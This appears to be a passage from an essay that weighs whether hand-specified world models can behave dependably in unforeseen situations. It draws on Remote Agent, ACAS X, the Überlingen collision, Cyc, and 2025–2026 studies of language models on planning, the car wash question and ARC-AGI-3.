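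| Condition | Remote Agent | ACAS X | Library proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built or restricted surroundings | One spacecraft, cruising between encounters | Airspace with rules for separation | A specified processor and operating system |
| Few kinds of event | Listed modes and commands | Aircraft movements and pilots' responses | Steps of a single-threaded program |
| Written scope | Listed subsystems and faults, but no exact boundary for correct behaviour | Explicit states, probabilities and costs | Limits stated in the theorem |
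| Check or fallback | Requests to abort, and a separate shut-off | Pilots and air traffic controllers | None in the theorem, but users can add some checks |

The first two conditions make it less likely that a situation will fall outside the model, and the other two limit the damage when one does. The first condition is that people built the surroundings, but they must also keep them stable or update the model in time. People had built everything in XCON's world, but they kept changing it. Deep Space 1 gained new software and goals after launch, but nobody could add a new kind of thruster.

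A list drawn from successes may include features that had nothing to do with the success, so a failure is a useful test of it. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. Both crews descended, the first following the controller and the second following TCAS.

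TCAS met the first two conditions well, since it worked in regulated airspace and had to deal with only a few kinds of manoeuvre. It largely met the third, since its logic specified how pilots should respond to an alert, but it had no adequate check for a pilot who did something else. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the collision would have been prevented if TCAS had recognised that the first aircraft was not complying and told the second to climb. The second aircraft's unit had the necessary information, because it was tracking the first one's altitude, but its rules did not allow it to reverse its instruction.

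This fits the list, since TCAS failed at the condition it did not meet. It still had a very good record of preventing collisions, largely because it met the others. Engineers later changed the rules to handle this particular situation, while ACAS X allows for variation in pilots' responses throughout its model.

The accident also shows that a human fallback can make things worse. The controller was an additional safeguard, but his instruction conflicted with the one from TCAS, and one crew followed him while the other followed TCAS. The engineers of Deep Space 1 had planned for this kind of conflict by having the ordinary fault-protection software shut down Remote Agent before stepping in, so the two could not send the spacecraft conflicting commands.

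## The argument from the historical record, premise by premise

Remote Agent and ACAS X worked in surroundings that people had built or restricted, so their success supports only the weak form of the assumption. The history of expert systems, Cyc and theories of action suggests an argument against the strong form, which extends to the open world:

1. Able groups tried to build hand-specified models at scale.
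2. Outside their scope these models failed, often without warning.
3. The cause was hand-specification itself.
4. General-purpose systems will meet situations that no designer listed.

So a hand-specified model gives no good ground to expect dependable behaviour in those situations.

The conclusion is that no one has good reason to expect a hand-specified model to be dependable in the open world, though one might still turn out to be. The argument depends mostly on the claim about why the old programs failed. If they had failed only because computers were slow, their failures would be poor evidence about a hand-specified model built today.

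### How many serious attempts there were

The claim that able groups tried is plainly true for narrow fields. Universities, hospitals and companies built so many expert systems that Gill could trace a large group of them from a single catalogue. Cyc was really the only large project on common sense in general, since few researchers took up Hayes's plan for naive physics.

One project is a small sample, and a different team might have done better. But Cyc's builders replaced much of the original design over forty years, in effect trying several designs on the same problem, and people still had to check each new assertion by hand at the end. This makes it less likely that one technical mistake explains the outcome. It doesn't rule out causes common to all the designs, such as the company's secrecy, which kept outsiders from finding its errors. The record therefore supports only a more limited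 premise, that many groups tried hand-specified models in narrow fields and one group tried to cover everyday knowledge.

### How often they failed silently

People remember striking failures better than quiet successes. The story of the car with measles is memorable, though probably nobody ever ran the program on a car. Nobody tells stories about the times an expert system happened to get an odd case right. Cyc's inference that two people who sat together knew each other was one such success, and there may have been many more.

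Nobody measured how often MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 failed outside their scope, because their trials used only suitable cases. The record is also biased toward undercounting failures, since a silent failure is recorded only if someone notices it, and a physician who followed a plausible but wrong prescription might never have learned that it was wrong.

The premise doesn't have to rest on a count of failures, because the way these programs work explains why they fail silently. A rule or axiom applies wherever its stated conditions hold, whether or not its author foresaw the case. The premise is therefore strong as a claim about what the programs do when an unforeseen situation matches their rules, though weak on how often that happens. The argument depends only on the first claim, since someone who doesn't know the failure rate has no good reason to expect a low one.

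### Missing probabilities, perception or learning

The old programs lacked several things besides a better way of acquiring knowledge, and any of these might have been the real cause.

Replacing certainty factors and defaults with proper probabilities might not have fixed hand-built models, because people can give a probability only to a possibility they have described. ACAS X used proper probabilities and still issued too many alerts on the parallel approaches that its model left out. People can also reserve a place for "something else", as Livingstone's engineers did with the "unknown" mode. This is an improvement, but it works only if the surprise affects a reading. The chain on the delivery robot's boat, for example, affected no reading until the robot rowed away.

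Better perception would also have helped, since MYCIN depended on a physician to describe the patient. But a camera produces brightness values, and something has to translate them into the model's terms. If the ontology has no term for chains, even a perfect picture of the chain won't change the plan.

The most plausible alternative explanation is that the programs couldn't learn. A program that added new terms and rules after every surprise would soon outgrow its original scope. But this explanation largely agrees with the premise it is supposed to replace, because it implies that a model people specify in advance and leave alone is not enough.

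None of this shows that learned models do any better than hand-built ones in situations nobody listed. The comparison was impossible in the 1980s because no learned model covered more than a narrow task. It is now possible with large language models, which learn from text.

### Language models on the old problems

In an early test from June 2025, Oka gave 13 language models or model versions the same prompt five times each. The prompt listed ten facts about a city, including a building about to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and asked which of them affected the route to a library. It then added a path closure and a trip to a museum. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several small open models scored 10 or less.

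These scores are weak evidence because they come from one prompt and the judge was also a contestant. Oka had also done most of the selecting by picking the ten facts that the language models had to sort, whereas Dennett's robot had to find one relevant fact among everything it could infer.

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) examined errors more closely, testing GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on questions about small artificial worlds of blocks, trucks and crates. In their method, a person first describes in plain English what each action requires and changes. The language model then works out the state of every object after each action, starting from the result of the previous one, and answers the question at the end. This often improved accuracy. On questions about the effects of actions in one world, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 52 to 100 percent. In another world, though, GPT-4o's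 accuracy at tracking the overall state fell from 80 to 53 percent.

Wu and Liu related the most common errors to the three classic problems:

- **Frame errors.** After an action, the language model changed the state of an unrelated object, or failed to change a related one.
- **Ramification errors.** When someone moves the top block of a stack to the table, nothing is left on the block underneath. The language model sometimes missed this.
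- **Qualification errors.** The language model failed to recognise that an action's requirements were met, or added requirements of its own.

The labels fit only loosely. A program with Reiter's axioms never changes a block's colour by accident. The qualification problem concerns requirements that nobody listed, but here people had supplied a complete list and the language models departed from it. A correct hand-built model would have made none of these errors, because they all occurred within a fully specified scope.

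Newer language models do far better in such worlds. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They wrote the tasks in PDDL, a standard planning language descended from STRIPS. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planners solved 234 within the limit of 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words.

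Gemini's results were uneven, however. In a domain about planetary rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 34. A language model's plans are not guaranteed to work, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validation program. The program could detect bad plans only because it had a formal model that described the actions exactly.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar unevenness in open language models with up to 27 billion parameters. On 1,040 questions, larger models were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change. Size helped much less with judging whether a situation could ever come about, or which facts every successful plan must bring about along the way. They did not test the largest systems, so this weakness may not extend to the ones that now match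 conventional planners.

### Walking to the car wash

In all these tests, people had described the world beforehand. A better test of the third premise would involve a condition that nobody mentioned. Such a test appeared in February 2026, when a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), one of several papers on the question, treats it as a modern example of the frame problem. It is at least as close to the qualification problem, since the plan fails because of a requirement the question doesn't state.

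Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that "drive" isn't proof of good reasoning, because a language model might simply prefer the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each pair an unstated condition rules out the tempting choice, and in the other a small edit removes the condition, for example by turning a couch that someone has to move into a lamp. A good reasoner should switch to the easy option when the condition disappears. These are the results for some of the ten language models, in versions available in July 2026:

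| | Cautious choice when the condition applies | Cautious choice when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro separated the two versions better than the human raters did, and only slightly. The human figures are also slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the raters largely agreed. Still, most of the language models took account of the unstated condition over 90 percent of the time, although nobody had written them a rule for it. A hand-built program would have needed a rule for each condition, or general knowledge from which to derive one, and this is where the old programs did worst.

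The language models had a weakness of their own. Li and colleagues tested seven open models with the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking faded gradually with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car there only shifted the balance towards driving, and six of the seven switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A written rule that the car must be at the car wash would apply at every distance.

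Predicting when a language model will get such a question right is also hard. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that a structured prompt raised one model's score on the car wash question from 0 to 85 percent. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same structure scored 100 percent in a ten-line prompt but between 0 and 30 percent inside a 60-line prompt of the kind used in commercial products. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many cases in which performance seems adequate until someone changes the wording slightly. An engineer can read MYCIN's list of organisms, but a language model has no comparable list.

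Hand-specification therefore seems to explain only one of McCarthy's two conditions of brittleness. It accounts for why the old programs were so hard to extend, since language models cover a vast range of subjects that nobody encoded for them. It does not explain why the programs failed without warning, because a language model's bad advice to walk also looks just like good advice. Any system that answers whatever its input format allows, without a separate check on its own competence, can fail in this way.

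Even the part about extending is not a clean experiment, because language models differ from Cyc in scale as well as method, and they learned from text that people wrote. An equally large body of hand-written axioms might do as well, but the labor of writing them is one of the reasons for thinking that hand-specification was the problem.

### Games without instructions

In a hand-specified model, knowledge is explicit and people write it in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark helps to separate these two features. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve all the games, while the leading language models scored under 1 percent.

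| 2026 | Language model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the perfect score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3 percent in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, the language model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a threefold gain for an earlier language model from similar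 settings.

How GPT-6 Astra played matters more for the argument than its score. According to ARC Prize, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, with objects, coordinates and logical rules written in a shorthand it devised. In a separate setup where it could also run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze. It then added rules for combat, represented moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. GPT-6 Astra extended its ontology during the game, whereas the formalization of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle had to be rewritten from scratch when oars were introduced.

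These models are explicit, but no person specified them. Their success suggests that the old programs were brittle because people had to choose the terms in advance and the programs couldn't revise them afterwards, not because they used symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued for symbolic world models, called the result extraordinarily vindicating. That is fair with regard to symbols, but the result also weakens the case for having people write them.

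Marcus also asked how robust the ability is, and the games can't settle that. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. A player can find out what a button does by pressing it, but a robot has already failed at a delivery if it learns that the boat is chained only after setting off with the customer's parcel.

### When a language model writes the formal model

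If language models can write explicit world models, people might get the reliability of rules without writing the rules themselves. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this approach. The language model writes a program that represents the world, and the program calculates the effect of each action the same way every time.

Language models certainly reduce the labour of building a world model. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used them to turn the rules of board games into programs, which a standard search method then used to choose moves. In Connect Four, the resulting player won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing moves directly. The language models for the whole study cost about $2, whereas the Halo Pilot spent around $10,000 to encode each page of chemistry. The comparison is uneven, since the rules of Connect Four are short,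 complete and probably in the models' training data. But even a thousand times the study's cost would be far less than the old projects spent.

Language models make more errors in the meaning of a planning description than in its form. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 96 percent of model-written descriptions were well formed, but only 25 to 34 percent had the intended meaning. Those figures come from an older benchmark, and translation has improved. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), current language models routinely produced correct formal goals from informal requests for testing video games. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous requests, which no translator could resolve without asking what was meant.

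These goals refer to a world that someone has already described. A PDDL description has one file for the kinds of objects and actions, and another for the particular objects, starting state and goal. The method in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) writes only the second file and assumes that the first is correct. Its planner and validator check whether a plan can run according to the files. If the first file included rowing but not mooring chains, the delivery robot's plan would pass.

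Aguilar Martín's main experiment measured the effect of such an omission. It used a chess-like game on a 25-square board, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general. If neither player has done so after 100 turns, the one with more pieces wins. This tiebreak decides about 2.5 percent of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players, who are better at protecting their generals.

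1. Aguilar Martín gave the language model the rules without the tiebreak, together with about 40 sample games between random players.
2. The language model wrote a program for the game, and had several chances to correct it.
3. A checker accepted the program only if it reproduced every move and result in the sample games.
4. The accepted program then guided a player against an opponent that used the same search method with the true rules.

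Nine of 20 programs passed the check, and in all nine cases the tiebreak had not decided any of the sample games. These nine programs scored 34.5 percent, counting a draw as half a win, while an equal match would give about 50 percent. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1 percent.

If a rule shows up in a fraction r of sample games, the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. The tiebreak shows up in 2.5 percent of games, so the chance that 40 games all miss it is 0.975^40, or about 36 percent. For a rule that shows up once in a thousand games, the chance is 96 percent, and bringing it below 1 percent would take about 4,600 games. The harm also depends on how much the missing rule matters, and in this experiment it mattered a great deal because good players kept steering into the part of the game that random players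 seldom reached.

More examples did not fix the programs. The language models, from the GPT-5 family, translated the rules they received but never inferred the missing one, even from examples chosen to show it. This finding may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra inferred the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. But the calculation does not depend on who writes the program, because neither a human nor a machine can learn a rule from a sample in which it never appears.

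Better-chosen tests can expose faults that random ones miss. In a second game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty program passed a check based on 2,000 random games, but replacing one of them with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. However, that player already had the correct rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules outside a game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) states that, for ARC-AGI-3, a complete check on a model of an unknown environment is generally unavailable.

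The next best thing is to keep checking the model. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that writes a model of each game in Python, tests it against everything it has observed so far, simplifies it, and plans with it before acting. The agent rewrites the model when an observation contradicts it. This removes much of the difficulty of extending a model, but the agent still learns of a missing rule only when the rule first affects what it observes.

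Language models might also help find missing conditions before anything goes wrong. Asked what could stop someone from rowing across a river, a current language model would probably mention a mooring chain, which the builders of the robot had forgotten. Thinking of the next condition has therefore become easier, as has writing it down. But the list still has no end, and somebody has to decide how much of it the robot should check. Li and colleagues' results suggest a further risk, since a robot would seldom set out if its language model produced conditions too readily.

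### Restricting the scope

The fourth premise, that general-purpose systems will meet situations no designer listed, is close to true by definition. The car wash question, for example, reached chat assistants without any designer having planned for it. A critic could reply that nobody has to build or use such a system without limits. Engineers could restrict a household robot to loading one dishwasher and arrange the kind of surroundings and fallbacks that made Remote Agent dependable.

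This reply is correct, but it defends only the weak form of the assumption. A robot that only loads one dishwasher is not a general-purpose system, and people want general-purpose systems because they can't list their needs in advance.

A compromise is to restrict the system's actions without restricting the situations in which it can act. Suppose a company lets a general-purpose assistant pay its invoices, with a hand-written rule that blocks any payment over $1,000 unless a manager approves it. The rule works in situations its author never imagined, because it depends only on the amount, which the program can always read. It doesn't require a model of suppliers, fraud or the reasons for a payment.

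The protection is equally narrow. The assistant could pay a false invoice for $5,000 in five instalments of $1,000, and the rule would allow each payment. A daily limit would not stop instalments paid a week apart. To block false invoices in general, the rule would have to refer to whether an invoice is honest, and the program would again need a model of the open world. Worden's proposed guardrail has this difficulty because it has to cover people's minds and interactions. The fourth premise therefore holds for systems with unrestricted tasks and surroundings, although a rule about a few observable actions can still be dependable inside such a system.

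### The argument that survives

With these corrections, the argument becomes:

1. Many able groups built hand-specified models for narrow fields, and one large project tried to cover common sense in general.
2. When an unforeseen situation matched the terms of these models, they could give wrong answers without warning. Nobody has measured how often this happened.
3. One important cause was that people fixed the terms and conditions in advance, and the programs could not revise them when the world turned out differently. The lack of warning has a wider cause, which affects learned models too.
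4. A system whose tasks and surroundings nobody restricts will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.

So a model specified in advance is not, by itself, a good reason to expect a system to behave dependably in those situations.

The words "by itself" are necessary because there could be other grounds, such as good results on unforeseen cases chosen by people outside the project, or a check that reliably stops the program when its terms do not fit. The new version also applies more widely than the original, since it covers any formal model that a language model writes once and nobody revises, however little that model cost, as well as Cyc. It does not cover a model that the system keeps testing and rewriting, although separate evidence is needed to show that such a model is dependable.
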